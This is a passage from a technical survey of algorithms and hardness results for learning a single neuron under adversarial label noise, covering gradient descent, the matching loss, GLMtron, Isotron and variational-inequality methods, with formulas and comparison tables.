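If no unit fits the data, fitting one also requires deciding which examples to leave on the flat side of the ReLU. Once that choice is made, finding the best weights is a convex problem. The difficulty is that there are as many choices as there are ways to divide the inputs with a hyperplane through the origin. For 100 inputs in general position, there are 200 ways in two dimensions and about 3 × 10²⁰ in 20 dimensions. Trying them all takes polynomial time when the dimension d is fixed, but not when d grows with the data.

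Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) and Dey, Wang and Xie each proved that finding the best weights for a single ReLU is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues point out in *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (2022) that the NP-hardness results for ReLU and sigmoid units also rule out efficient approximation within any constant factor, but only for proper methods, which must return a neuron. An improper method may return any efficiently computable function, which might predict well without being a neuron.

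### Arbitrary inputs rule out every constant factor

Diakonikolas and colleagues closed this gap with two results. Both cover improper methods and every non-constant activation that approaches a finite limit on at least one side. The ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and Swish meet this condition, but the identity and leaky ReLU do not.

Their first result concerns statistical-query methods, which see the data only through averages, each accurate to within some tolerance. The proof hides a parity inside a neuron. Take four bits, each 1 or −1, and let the label be 1 if their product is 1 and 0 otherwise. The product depends only on the sum s of the bits, and applying a ReLU to 1 − s²/4 gives 1 at s = 0 and 0 at s = ±2 and ±4. This matches the label on 14 of the 16 inputs and fails only when all four bits are equal. Expanding the square gives

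1 − s²/4 = −½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄ + x₃x₄)

If we supply the six products as inputs, a single ReLU unit with all its weights equal to −½ therefore almost computes the parity.

In the full proof, the label is the parity of K bits hidden among n. A statistical-query method needs about n^K queries, or a tolerance of about n^(−K), to distinguish such labels from coin flips. Some polynomial of degree about K^(3/4) in the sum of the K bits matches the parity unless the sum is unusually large, which becomes rare as K grows. When the sum is that large, the polynomial is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The new inputs are all products of up to about K^(3/4) of the n bits, so there are N ≈ n^(K^(3/4)) of them. The query count n^K is then about N^(K^(1/4)), which grows faster than any fixed power of N because K grows like log n.

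If a method always returned a function whose loss was at most a constant C times that of the best neuron, we could use that loss to distinguish hidden parity labels from coin flips. With parity labels, some neuron has a loss as close to zero as desired, so the method must return a function with a small loss. With coin-flip labels, no function has an average squared error below ¼.

The second result covers all polynomial-time algorithms but depends on an assumption about XOR formulas. Such a formula is a list of equations, each fixing the product of K variables that are 1 or −1. In a long random list, every assignment satisfies only about half of the equations. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random list from one in which a single assignment satisfies all but a small fraction η of the equations, even when the list has about n^(b√K log K) equations for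 some constant b. If the assignment satisfied every equation, Gaussian elimination would solve the problem. The best known efficient algorithm for the noisy version needs about n^(K/2) equations.

Here each equation becomes a training example, and the hidden assignment becomes the weights. The fraction η alone would rule out only some factors C. To rule out every constant factor, Diakonikolas and colleagues combine many equations into one example and label it by majority vote, which makes the exceptions arbitrarily rare.

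An average-case assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that an ordinary NP-hardness proof for improper learning would have consequences that complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The obstacle is computational, since a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to find good weights.

### Gaussian inputs still rule out OPT + ε

With standard Gaussian inputs, a constant factor becomes possible, but C = 1 does not. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) rules out C = 1 by assuming that Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies, takes nearly exponential time to solve. In this problem, an algorithm receives linear equations, modulo a whole number q, in a hidden vector of whole numbers. Each right-hand side contains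 a small random error, and the algorithm must distinguish these equations from ones with completely random right-hand sides.

The reduction produces labels that form stripes. For a long hidden vector s, the label is 1 where ⌊s·x⌋ is even and −1 where it is odd. Telling these labels from coin flips is as hard as Learning with Errors. The labels are a periodic function of one projection, like the cosine units that Song and colleagues proved hard.

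No ReLU comes close to fitting the stripes, but one has a slight correlation with them, of order 1/‖s‖². If a function g with mean square 1 has correlation c with the labels, then

E[(y − c·g(x))²] = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

When the labels are coin flips, no function has a squared error below 1. A method whose squared error was always within, say, c²/3 of the best ReLU's would therefore detect the stripes.

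The resulting lower bound on the running time is roughly d raised to the power 1/(ε log² d)^a, for any a below ½. It applies when ε is somewhat smaller than 1/log² d but not so small that brute force is faster. The best known algorithm takes time d^poly(1/ε), which is polynomial in d for fixed ε, but the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks.

In this construction, even the best ReLU does barely better than the zero function, so a method could ignore the stripes and still meet a guarantee with C = 2. The hardness of reaching OPT + ε therefore does not conflict with the constant-factor methods below.

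### How far wrong labels can push gradient descent

From here on, v stands for the weights that attain OPT, and again p = w·x and q = v·x. The inner product that decides whether a gradient step brings w closer to v now has two parts:

∇L(w)·(w − v) = E[(σ(p) − σ(q))σ′(p)(p − q)] + E[(σ(q) − y)σ′(p)(p − q)]

The first part of the expression is the signal, which is the whole expression when v fits every label. The second part comes from errors in the labels. If these errors average to zero at every input, the second part vanishes, and Frei and colleagues prove that gradient descent then reaches OPT + ε. An adversary can instead choose the errors so that the second part opposes the signal.

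Suppose the slope of σ always lies between γ and Γ, and let D be the root-mean-square of p − q. The signal is at least γ²D². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second part is at most √(2·OPT)·ΓD in size. Small gradient steps therefore bring w closer to v until

D ≤ √(2·OPT)·Γ/γ²

At that point the loss is at most 2(1 + (Γ/γ)⁴)·OPT. Wrong labels can stop the search early, but only at a distance proportional to √OPT, and squaring that distance gives a loss proportional to OPT.

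Frei and colleagues refine this argument to obtain the factor 12(Γ/γ)³ + 2 for plain full-batch gradient descent started at w = 0. They assume bounded inputs and labels, a strictly increasing activation, and a vector v of length at most 1. The required number of examples is of order 1/ε² and does not depend on d.

For a leaky ReLU with slopes 1 and 0.1, the factor is 12,002, so the guarantee is useful only if the best neuron fits the labels almost perfectly. For a sigmoid, γ is the sigmoid's smallest slope over the weighted sums that can occur, and Frei and colleagues allow sums up to twice the length of the longest input. The factor is about 164 for inputs of length at most 1 and exceeds 10⁵¹ for inputs of length up to 20. Because the factor depends on the size of the weighted sums, the theorem is consistent with the hardness result for arbitrary inputs, whose examples have weighted sums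 that can grow with the dimension.

For a ReLU, γ is zero, so the argument fails. If the inputs meet the density condition of Yehudai and Shamir, Frei and colleagues still prove a bound of order √OPT, with about 1/ε⁴ examples. When OPT is 0.0001, √OPT is 0.01, a hundred times larger. Frei and colleagues did not know whether this weaker bound was due to their proof or to the non-convexity of the loss.

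### Stationary points that are good enough

The weaker guarantee came from the proof, at least for well-behaved inputs. *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) obtains O(OPT) for the ReLU with gradient descent on the squared loss. It assumes that the inputs have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and that their projections onto every plane have enough density near the origin and exponentially decaying tails. All log-concave distributions centered and scaled in this way qualify, including the Gaussian.

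They prove that, for the ReLU, every stationary point within 90° of v has a loss of order OPT. We can estimate the constant for standard Gaussian inputs. The signal is at least 0.226‖w − v‖² for any non-zero w within 90° of v, and the wrong labels contribute at most √OPT·‖w − v‖. The two must cancel at a stationary point, so ‖w − v‖ is at most about 4.4√OPT and the loss is at most about 22·OPT.

Bad stationary points may still exist on the far side, but gradient descent avoids them by starting at w = 0. About dW² examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, where W bounds the length of the weight vector. The result covers all increasing activations whose slope is bounded above everywhere and has a positive lower bound when the weighted sum is positive.

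Bounded activations need an extra precaution because, as Diakonikolas and colleagues prove, the squared loss can have a local minimum where it is at least ½, even with Gaussian inputs and an arbitrarily small OPT. For example, let σ be the ramp with σ(z) = z between −1 and 1 and constant beyond, and let the true weights be Ru, where u has length 1 and R = 1,000. Nearly all outputs are then 1 or −1. The adversary changes only the labels in the thin strip where |u·x| < 2/R, replacing them with the outputs of the opposite unit, which has weights −Ru.

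The gradient is zero at −Ru because the unit fits every label inside the strip and its slope is zero outside it. Small changes to the weights worsen the fit inside the strip and reduce the loss elsewhere by almost nothing, so −Ru is a local minimum. Its loss is about 2, four times the loss of a unit that always outputs zero. The true weights have a loss of only about 0.002, because the strip contains so few inputs.

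The adversary can do this so easily because the loss is almost flat for long weight vectors. Adding a small penalty (ρ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, with ρ of order OPT³, makes these flat regions slope down towards the origin. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that every stationary point of the penalised loss then has a squared loss of order OPT. Gradient descent on the penalised loss needs about d/ε examples, which is nearly optimal. No earlier polynomial-time method achieved a constant factor for the sigmoid, even with Gaussian inputs.

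### Discrete and heavy-tailed inputs

The density condition excludes discrete inputs, and exponential tails exclude many real data sets. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, need neither. Their main condition concerns only the examples on which the best neuron is clearly active:

E[xxᵀ · 1{v·x ≥ γ‖v‖}] has no eigenvalue below λ

for some positive constants γ and λ. These examples must vary in every direction. For inputs whose coordinates are independently 1 or −1 and v along the first axis, the matrix is half the identity, so λ = ½.

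The tails may be as heavy as r⁻ᵏ with k > 4. The method then needs about d(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)) examples, which is d/ε² for k = 5 and d/ε for k = 6. With exponential tails, it needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The running time is proportional to the size of the data.

Wang and colleagues run mini-batch SGD on the matching loss, the convex loss whose gradient omits the factor σ′. With arbitrary labels, the matching loss and the squared loss have different minimisers. Wang and colleagues show that this does limited harm, because the gradient still pulls towards v, with a strength proportional to the distance, except in a small region around v. In that region the squared loss is already at most a constant times OPT, where the constant depends on γ, λ and the activation's slopes.

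In a related problem, the inputs at test time follow a different distribution from those in training. In *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024), Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues minimise the squared loss under the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. They work with the original non-convex loss, updating the weights and the worst-case distribution together.

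### A ReLU with a very negative bias

The factors above get worse if the neuron is active only on rare inputs. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* gives a one-dimensional example of how tiny changes to the labels can mislead gradient descent. In a version with specific numbers, x is a standard Gaussian and the neuron is max(x − 4, 0). The labels are correct for positive x, but the adversary changes them from 0 to 0.00025 for negative x.

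The neuron has a loss of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the zero function's, so a constant-factor method has to find something like it. A gradient step uses averages like E[xy] to estimate the direction in which the labels increase. The correct labels contribute 0.00003 to this average and the tiny wrong ones contribute −0.00010, so the total has the wrong sign. The loss depends on the square of a label's error, but the gradient changes in direct proportion to the error, so an adversary who makes small errors on many inputs can change the gradient a lot while adding little to the loss.

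In high dimensions, the same effect makes every correlational method fail, including gradient descent on the squared loss. As the bias becomes more negative, more of the ReLU's variance moves into Hermite polynomials of high degree. An adversary can then remove the low-degree part from the labels with only a small change relative to the whole, leaving labels with a high information exponent. Under the resulting lower bound, a correlational method with a constant-factor guarantee needs either exponentially many averages or an accuracy of d^(−F), where F grows without limit as ε shrinks.

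Ignoring small labels avoids the problem. The same paper gives the first polynomial-time constant-factor method for a ReLU with any bias b, which keeps only examples with |y| ≥ 1/|b|. In the example, this threshold is 0.25 and discards all the wrong labels. The method then averages xxᵀ over the remaining examples and uses the leading eigenvector of that average as a rough direction for v. Gradient steps with reweighted inputs then improve the direction. The number of examples needed is polynomial in d, 1/ε and W.

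With a better start, the plain gradient is enough for a constant-factor guarantee. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, proves this for gradient descent on the sphere, assuming Gaussian inputs, weights of length 1 and a starting angle at most of order 1/t, where t is the threshold of the ReLU. Its general theorem also allows activations that rise and fall, with a factor that depends on the starting point. Finding a good start is the hard part, as it is in the search phase of one-pass SGD.

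Their main result is that a learner that can choose any input and request its label needs only about d + min(1/p, 1/ε) labels, up to logarithms and for a fixed W, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the best ReLU is active. Once it finds one active input, it can request labels for others nearby. A learner that can only pick from a given pool of random inputs needs about d/ε labels, unless the pool is extremely large.

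### Adding noise to the inputs

For Gaussian inputs, Zarifis and colleagues obtained a factor C that does not depend on slopes or biases. The same C holds for every known increasing activation with a bounded slope. If the slope is at most b, their method needs about d(bW)²/ε + d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

Take w and v of length 1, at an angle θ. Most updates in this literature move w along the average of y·h(w·x)·x, after removing the part parallel to w. The squared loss uses h = σ′, and the matching loss uses h = 1. If we scale h so that its mean square is 1, the movement towards v is at least

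G sin²θ − √(2·OPT)·sin θ, where G = E[σ′(v·x)h(w·x)]

The first term is the signal from the correct labels. One factor of sin θ appears because only the part of x perpendicular to w contributes. Integration by parts over that part of x produces the other factor and turns σ into σ′. The second term is the most that wrong labels can subtract from the signal. The first term is larger than the second as long as sin θ exceeds √(2·OPT)/G, so a larger G lets the search continue to smaller angles.

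By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, G is largest when h(z) is proportional to the average of σ′(v·x) given w·x = z. Under this condition, v·x equals z cos θ plus sin θ times an independent Gaussian variable, so the average is σ′ smoothed by Gaussian noise.

The table compares the three choices when the activation rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.001 and θ = 30°. The interval is at z = 0 in one case and at z = 3 in the other. The OPT columns give the values of OPT below which the update is certain to move towards v.

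| Choice of h | G, rise at 0 | OPT below | G, rise at 3 | OPT below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope σ′ (squared loss) | 0.016 | 0.00003 | 0.0012 | 0.0000002 |
| Constant (matching loss) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0044 | 0.000002 |
| Blurred slope | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.037 | 0.0002 |

The squared loss gives weight only to inputs for which w·x lies in the narrow interval, and for few of these does v·x lie there too. The matching loss weights all inputs equally, which works well when the rise is at 0. When the rise is at 3, most inputs provide no information about v but still have wrong labels. The blurred slope gives weight to inputs near the rise and adapts its width to the angle.

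Zarifis and colleagues blur the slope by adding noise to the inputs. They replace each x with ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is a fresh standard Gaussian vector, and keep the label unchanged. Averaging the gradient over z replaces σ′ with its blurred version. The ideal ρ is cos θ, but θ is unknown, so the algorithm starts with more noise and reduces it as w approaches v.

Two further steps complete the proof. The method needs an initial angle of at most about 1/√(log(1/ε)), which a random start does not provide. To find a rough starting direction, it replaces each label with 1 if the label exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, then applies an existing method for two-valued labels. Finally, Zarifis and colleagues must show that a small angle means a small loss. For increasing activations, they prove that the high-degree Hermite terms, which could make the loss large even at small angles, are no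 larger than the signal.

### Unknown activations

*Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee with a universal constant to activations the learner does not know. OPT is then the lowest loss over all weights and all increasing activations with a bounded slope. The number of examples needed grows to d² times a polynomial in 1/ε, W and the bound on the slope.

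Without σ, the learner cannot compute the blurred slope. Estimating σ and differentiating the estimate may not work, because a function close to σ can have a very different derivative. Instead, for each value z, the learner can average y times the part of x perpendicular to w over inputs with w·x = z. With correct labels, these average vectors all lie on the line through the part of v perpendicular to w, but wrong labels add other directions. Multiplying each average vector by its own transpose and averaging over z gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors show where w should move. The resulting update is not the gradient of any particular loss.

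The next table shows which of these methods use the plain gradient of the squared loss. The sample sizes omit logarithms and factors that depend on W, the activation and the input distribution.

| Method | Activation | Inputs | Loss guarantee | Examples | Plain gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues (2020) | Strictly increasing | Bounded | O(OPT), factor depends on slopes | 1/ε² | Yes |
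| Frei and colleagues (2020) | ReLU | Bounded, spread out | O(√OPT) | 1/ε⁴ | Yes |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2022) | Sigmoid and similar | Well-behaved | O(OPT) | d/ε | Yes, with a small penalty |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2022) | ReLU and similar | Well-behaved | O(OPT) | d | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | ReLU and similar | Discrete or heavy-tailed allowed | O(OPT) | d to d(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)) | No, matching loss |
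| *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation* (2024) | ReLU with any bias | Gaussian | O(OPT) | Polynomial in d, 1/ε | No |
| Zarifis and colleagues (2025) | Any increasing, bounded slope | Gaussian | O(OPT), universal factor | d/ε² | No, noisy inputs |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Same, but unknown | Gaussian | O(OPT), universal factor | d²·poly(1/ε) | No |

### Getting closer to OPT

A universal constant can still be large, and these theorems do not give its value. For the ReLU, Frei and colleagues report that an improper method published in 2020 by Diakonikolas, Goel and others reaches (1 + δ)·OPT + ε for any δ > 0. The computation needed to approach a factor of 1 is clearer for classification. In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) prove a statistical-query lower bound for learning functions with values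 1 and −1 to within (1 + c) times the lowest error rate. For a single halfspace, the bound grows like d raised to a power of order 1/c², even with Gaussian inputs.

The guarantee can also be improved by applying the factor C to only part of OPT. Purely random label noise adds the same amount to the loss of every function, so multiplying it by C weakens the guarantee unnecessarily. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) avoids this for sums of ReLU units with positive output weights and no biases. Its factor multiplies only the misfit between the network and the average label at each input, but still depends on the network's width and the desired accuracy.

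The strongest results require Gaussian inputs. When Wang and colleagues published their method in August 2025, no efficient constant-factor method existed for a ReLU with an arbitrary known bias under broader classes of well-behaved inputs. They describe the halfspace as a significant bottleneck. A halfspace outputs only whether the weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

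## Can the non-convexity be avoided by changing the loss or the update?

The non-convexity can be avoided if the activation is increasing. Leaving the factor σ′(w·x) out of the least-squares gradient step turns it into a gradient step on a convex loss, called the matching loss. If the labels are the output of a unit with weights v plus zero-mean noise, v minimises both this loss and the expected squared loss, and the matching loss has no bad minima. If no unit fits the data, the minimiser of the matching loss can have a much larger squared error than the best unit.

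### The matching loss

The matching loss of a weighted sum z on a label y is the integral of the unit's error:

ℓ(z, y) = ∫₀^z (σ(t) − y) dt = G(z) − yz

where G is the integral of σ from 0. Auer and colleagues start the integral at the sum whose output equals the label, which makes the smallest loss zero. The two versions differ by an amount that depends only on y, so they have the same minimisers.

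The first derivative in z is σ(z) − y and the second is σ′(z). For a neuron, z is w·x, and the chain rule gives

- the gradient (σ(w·x) − y)x,
- the Hessian σ′(w·x)xxᵀ.

The matching loss is convex for an increasing activation because its curvature in any direction u, σ′(w·x)(u·x)², is never negative. The Hessian does not depend on the label, so bad labels can move the minimum but cannot make the loss non-convex. The ReLU has no second derivative at 0, but its matching loss is still convex because the loss's derivative with respect to z = w·x is σ(z) − y, which never decreases as z increases.

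| Activation | Matching loss, up to terms without z | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | ½(z − y)² | Squared loss |
| Sigmoid | ln(1 + e^z) − yz | Cross-entropy |
| ReLU | ½max(0, z)² − yz | |

The sigmoid row follows from the definition of cross-entropy, which is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p) for output p. Since −ln(1 − p) = ln(1 + e^z) and −ln p = ln(1 + e^z) − z, the cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^z) − yz.

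If a label lies outside the range of σ, the matching loss on that example may have no minimum. With a ReLU and a negative label, for instance, the loss falls without limit as z decreases. The average loss over a data set usually still has a minimum, because the losses on other examples rise enough to offset the fall.

The examples (10, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.25), which give a sigmoid unit a spurious minimum under least squares, show the difference. The table lists the slope of each loss, summed over both examples. The squared loss includes the usual factor of ½.

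| w | Slope, squared loss | Slope, matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.00000015 | −5.7 |
| −1.57 (spurious minimum) | 0 | −5.5 |
| −1 | 0.012 | −5.4 |
| −0.53 (top of the barrier) | 0 | −5.3 |
| 0 | −0.081 | −0.3 |
| 0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 4.8 |

The matching loss has one minimum, near w = 0.013. This is almost the same as the least-squares minimum because the sigmoid's slope there is close to ¼ on both examples, so omitting the slope from the gradient hardly changes their relative weights. Full-batch gradient descent on the average matching loss, with a step size of 0.1, goes from w = −1, where least squares gets trapped, to 0.0135 in five steps.

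### The update without the slope

The stochastic gradient step on the matching loss is

w ← w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x

This is the least-squares step without σ′(w·x), so a saturated unit with a large error now takes a large step. In the earlier example with label 0, x = 1 and η = 1, the least-squares update took about 22,000 steps to bring the weighted sum from 10 to 0, while the new update takes 11. A ReLU example with a positive label and a negative weighted sum also changes the weights, so coordinates that were dead under least squares start to change.

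The update also works for the perceptron's step activation, whose slope is useless for training. If the outputs and labels are 0 or 1, the error is zero unless the unit misclassifies the example, so the update becomes the perceptron's rule.

For a ReLU with standard Gaussian inputs, the population gradient of the matching loss is (w − v)/2. The loss is therefore quadratic with the same curvature in every direction, and a single gradient step of size 2 reaches v from any starting point. On the squared loss, a gradient step of the same size from a non-zero w reaches v only if w points in the direction of v.

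### GLMtron

Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*, gave this update a guarantee in squared error. Their algorithm, GLMtron, starts at w = 0 and takes full-batch steps of size 1, so there is nothing to tune. They assume that

- the inputs have length at most 1 and the labels lie between 0 and 1,
- the average label at x is σ(v·x), with ‖v‖ ≤ W,
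- σ is non-decreasing and its slope never exceeds 1.

With high probability, one of roughly the first W√n steps then gives a unit whose outputs have a mean squared difference from the true unit's of order W/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The dimension does not appear in this bound. A separate validation set is enough to identify such a step.

The proof tracks the squared distance from w to v. Suppose first that there is no noise, and write pᵢ = w·xᵢ and qᵢ = v·xᵢ. One step reduces the squared distance by

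(2/n) Σᵢ (σ(qᵢ) − σ(pᵢ))(qᵢ − pᵢ) − ‖(1/n) Σᵢ (σ(qᵢ) − σ(pᵢ))xᵢ‖²

Let E be the average of (σ(qᵢ) − σ(pᵢ))², the unit's squared error on the training inputs. The first term is at least 2E, because the slope is at most 1 and so the outputs differ by no more than the sums do. The second term is at most E, because the inputs have length at most 1. The squared distance therefore falls by at least E at every step. It starts at no more than W² and cannot become negative, so at least one of the first T steps has an error of at most W²/T.

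Label noise adds the average of (yᵢ − σ(qᵢ))xᵢ to each update. This average is a random vector whose length r is of order 1/√n. Each step then makes progress of at least E − 5Wr. While E exceeds 6Wr, that progress is at least Wr, which can happen for at most W/r steps.

The proof does not need a lower limit on the slope, so it covers saturated units, for which the least-squares guarantees become extremely weak. However, it guarantees only good predictions, not that w is close to v. The constants are also large. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the bound 6Wr is about 0.27 for W = 10, whereas always predicting ½ has an error of at most 0.25. For W = 1, the bound is 0.027.

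### Isotron: learning the activation too

Kalai and Sastry's Isotron (2009), which preceded GLMtron, does not require σ to be known. Each iteration sorts the examples by their current weighted sums and fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the labels. If the labels in this order are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the fitted values are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The algorithm then updates the weights as GLMtron does, with the fitted function in place of σ.

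Kalai and Sastry's guarantee requires new examples at every iteration. Kakade and colleagues removed this requirement by also limiting the slope of the fitted function to 1. Their version, L-Isotron, has an error of order (W²/n)^(1/4), or (dW²/n)^(1/3) if that is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Both rates are slower than GLMtron's n^(−1/2).

The slope limit can reduce error in practice. In one simulation with 400 inputs and 600 examples, only the first input affected the labels, which were 0 or 1. Where both labels were equally likely, Isotron used the irrelevant inputs to fit the random labels. Its squared error, divided by the variance of the labels, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 for L-Isotron.

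On five real data sets, the differences were small. On the concrete data, for example, L-Isotron had a normalised error of 0.35, GLMtron 0.40 and logistic regression 0.39. On the wine data, linear regression was best, with an error of 0.73 against 0.78 for L-Isotron. A heuristic that alternates between fitting σ and running gradient descent on w performed about as well as the new algorithms, so their main advantage on ordinary data is that they have guarantees and the heuristic does not.

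### The true weights as the root of a vector field

Juditsky and Nemirovski (2019), in *Signal recovery by Stochastic Optimization*, reach the same update without starting from a loss. They look for the weights at which the average of the update is zero. Define

F(w) = E[σ(w·x)x]

If the average label at x is σ(v·x), the average of (σ(w·x) − y)x is F(w) − F(v), which is zero at w = v. For a non-decreasing σ, F is monotone, which means that

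(F(w) − F(w′))·(w − w′) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w′·x))(w·x − w′·x)] ≥ 0

for all w and w′. Their theorem needs three assumptions besides the correct average label:

- σ is continuous and non-decreasing, and F is well defined.
- v lies in a known bounded convex set, on which F is strongly monotone. This means that the inner product above is at least κ‖w − w′‖² for some κ > 0.
- The average of ‖yx‖² is at most M², whichever weights in the set are the true ones.

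For example, it is enough for σ to have a continuous positive slope and grow no faster than a polynomial, for the inputs to have finite moments of every order and vary in every direction, and for the noise to have bounded variance. The noise need not be Gaussian, and its variance may depend on x.

Juditsky and Nemirovski give two ways to estimate v. The first replaces the expectation with an average over the data. The averaged field may have no root in the allowed set, so they solve a variational inequality, which means finding a ŵ in the set such that the field at every other allowed w has a non-negative inner product with w − ŵ. For one unit with a scalar output, this is the same as minimising the average matching loss over the set. For units with several outputs, the field may not be the gradient of any loss, but the problem remains tractable.

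The second estimate takes one stochastic step per observation, with step size 1/(κ(k + 1)) at step k, and moves w back to the nearest allowed point whenever it leaves the set. After K observations,

E‖w_K − v‖² ≤ 4M²/(κ²(K + 1))

The proof is a short induction. Let D_k be the expected squared distance after k steps. Strong monotonicity shrinks it, and the randomness of the step adds a little:

D_k ≤ (1 − 2/(k + 1))D_{k−1} + 4M²/(κ²(k + 1)²)

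If D_{k−1} is at most C/k, with C = 4M²/κ², the right-hand side is at most C/(k + 1), which is the claim for the next step.

For a ReLU with 100 standard Gaussian inputs, weights of length at most 1 and noise of variance 1, κ is ½ and M² is 151. After 40,000 observations the bound is 0.06, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.25 from v.

Saturation still affects the bound through κ. For a sigmoid with standard Gaussian inputs, κ is about 0.14 if the weights have length at most 1, but about 0.0012 if their length can be up to 10. The factor 1/κ² is then more than 10,000 times larger. A convex loss can be nearly flat, and weights in a flat region are hard to estimate precisely.

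Juditsky and Nemirovski's experiments compared the two estimates with each other but not with nonlinear least squares. They used the sigmoid, identity, ReLU and ramp functions, with 100 inputs and 400 to 40,000 observations. The averaged estimate was slightly more accurate than the stochastic one but took much longer to compute. The distance to v fell roughly in proportion to 1/√K for both estimates, as the theorem predicts.

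### Dependent data and a weaker condition

Later work relaxes the assumption of independent observations. In *"Generalized" generalized linear models*, Juditsky, Nemirovski and colleagues (2023) allow the average of each response to depend on earlier ones, as in a record of wildfires across regions and dates. They also give error bounds that the user can compute as the data arrives. In *Multiscale replay*, Nakul, Li and Pananjady (2026) consider inputs from a Markov chain, where neighbouring observations resemble each other. Their method stores the observations, starts with ones far apart in time, which are nearly independent, and gradually reduces the gaps. It does not require knowing how quickly the dependence between observations fades. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) includes a streaming-data version of the neuron problem among its examples.

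Zhu, Lee and Xie (2025), in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood*, replace strong monotonicity with a condition that compares w only with the solution:

(F(w) − F(v))·(w − v) ≥ μ‖w − v‖² for some μ > 0

Under this condition the estimate is within about √(d/n)/μ of v, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the data. A bounded activation cannot satisfy the condition for all w, because the left side grows only in proportion to ‖w − v‖. It can satisfy the condition for w in a bounded set, even if the activation is completely flat in places, provided the examples on which the true unit is not saturated vary in every direction.

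Zhu and colleagues compared the new update with gradient descent on the likelihood for count data with mean ln(1 + e^z). With 20 inputs and 500 examples, the squared distance to the true weights after 50 iterations was 0.28 for the new update and 0.40 for maximum likelihood. Both used the same shrinking step sizes, which puts the slower method at a disadvantage. At convergence, maximum likelihood was slightly more accurate, so the new update's advantage in this experiment was speed. On hourly bike rentals, the new update predicted better with the same activation, but results with a clipped exponential were mixed.

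### Does the activation have to be increasing?

An increasing activation guarantees convexity for every data set. Some other activations work for particular inputs, because averaging over the inputs can make F monotone even if σ is not. Zhu and colleagues give the example σ(z) = z + sin 2z, whose slope falls as low as −1. They check their condition only for a solution at z = 0, but with standard Gaussian inputs

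F(w) = (1 + 2e^(−2‖w‖²))w

and this field is strongly monotone with κ ≈ 0.11, so the update can find any v.

GELU and Swish are even simpler. Like the ReLU, they satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so if the inputs are symmetric around zero with covariance Σ, averaging the contributions of x and −x gives F(w) = ½Σw. On the population, the update then behaves as it does in linear regression for all three activations, and the dips in GELU and Swish cause none of the difficulties that they cause for least squares.

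The method fails for the square activation when the inputs are symmetric, so phase retrieval needs a different method. The contributions of x and −x cancel, which makes F(w) zero for every w. More generally, the update depends on the label only through yx. For standard Gaussian inputs and ‖v‖ = 1, the average of yx is c₁v, where c₁ is the coefficient of the linear Hermite polynomial in the expansion of σ. If the activation has information exponent 2 or more, then c₁ = 0 and the average of yx contains no information about v.

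### When no unit fits the data

With realizable or noisy labels, least squares and the matching loss both have their population minimum at v, but with arbitrary labels their minima can be at different points. For the earlier ReLU examples (1, 1) and (−1, 2), the summed squared error has its minimum of 1 at w = −2. The summed matching loss has slope w + 1, so its only minimum is at w = −1, where the squared error is 2.

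The gap can be arbitrarily large. For the examples (10, 1) and (−1, 10), the matching loss is smallest at w = 0, where the squared error is 101, while w = −10 has a squared error of 1. At w = 0 the unit's output is off by 1 on the first example and by 10 on the second, but the update multiplies each error by its input, so the two contributions cancel.

If the activation's slope always lies between α > 0 and β, the damage is limited. In *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that minimising the matching loss to within ε gives a squared error of at most

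(β/α)·OPT + 2βε

Here OPT is the smallest squared error, without the factor ½, of any unit with the same activation and ‖w‖ ≤ W. Subtracting the matching loss's minimum for the given label y, and changing the variable of integration from the sum t to the output u = σ(t), turns the loss at output p into the integral of (u − y)/σ′ from y to p. Since σ′ is between α and β, this integral is between (p − y)²/(2β) and (p − y)²/(2α). The squared error of the unit that minimises the matching loss is therefore at most 2β times its matching loss. Its matching loss is no larger than that of the best least-squares unit, which is at most OPT/(2α), so its squared error is at most (β/α)·OPT.

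For a leaky ReLU with slopes 1 and 0.1 the factor is 10. The corresponding factor that Frei and colleagues proved for plain gradient descent on the squared loss is 12,002. For the sigmoid, Gollakota and colleagues prove a bound proportional to

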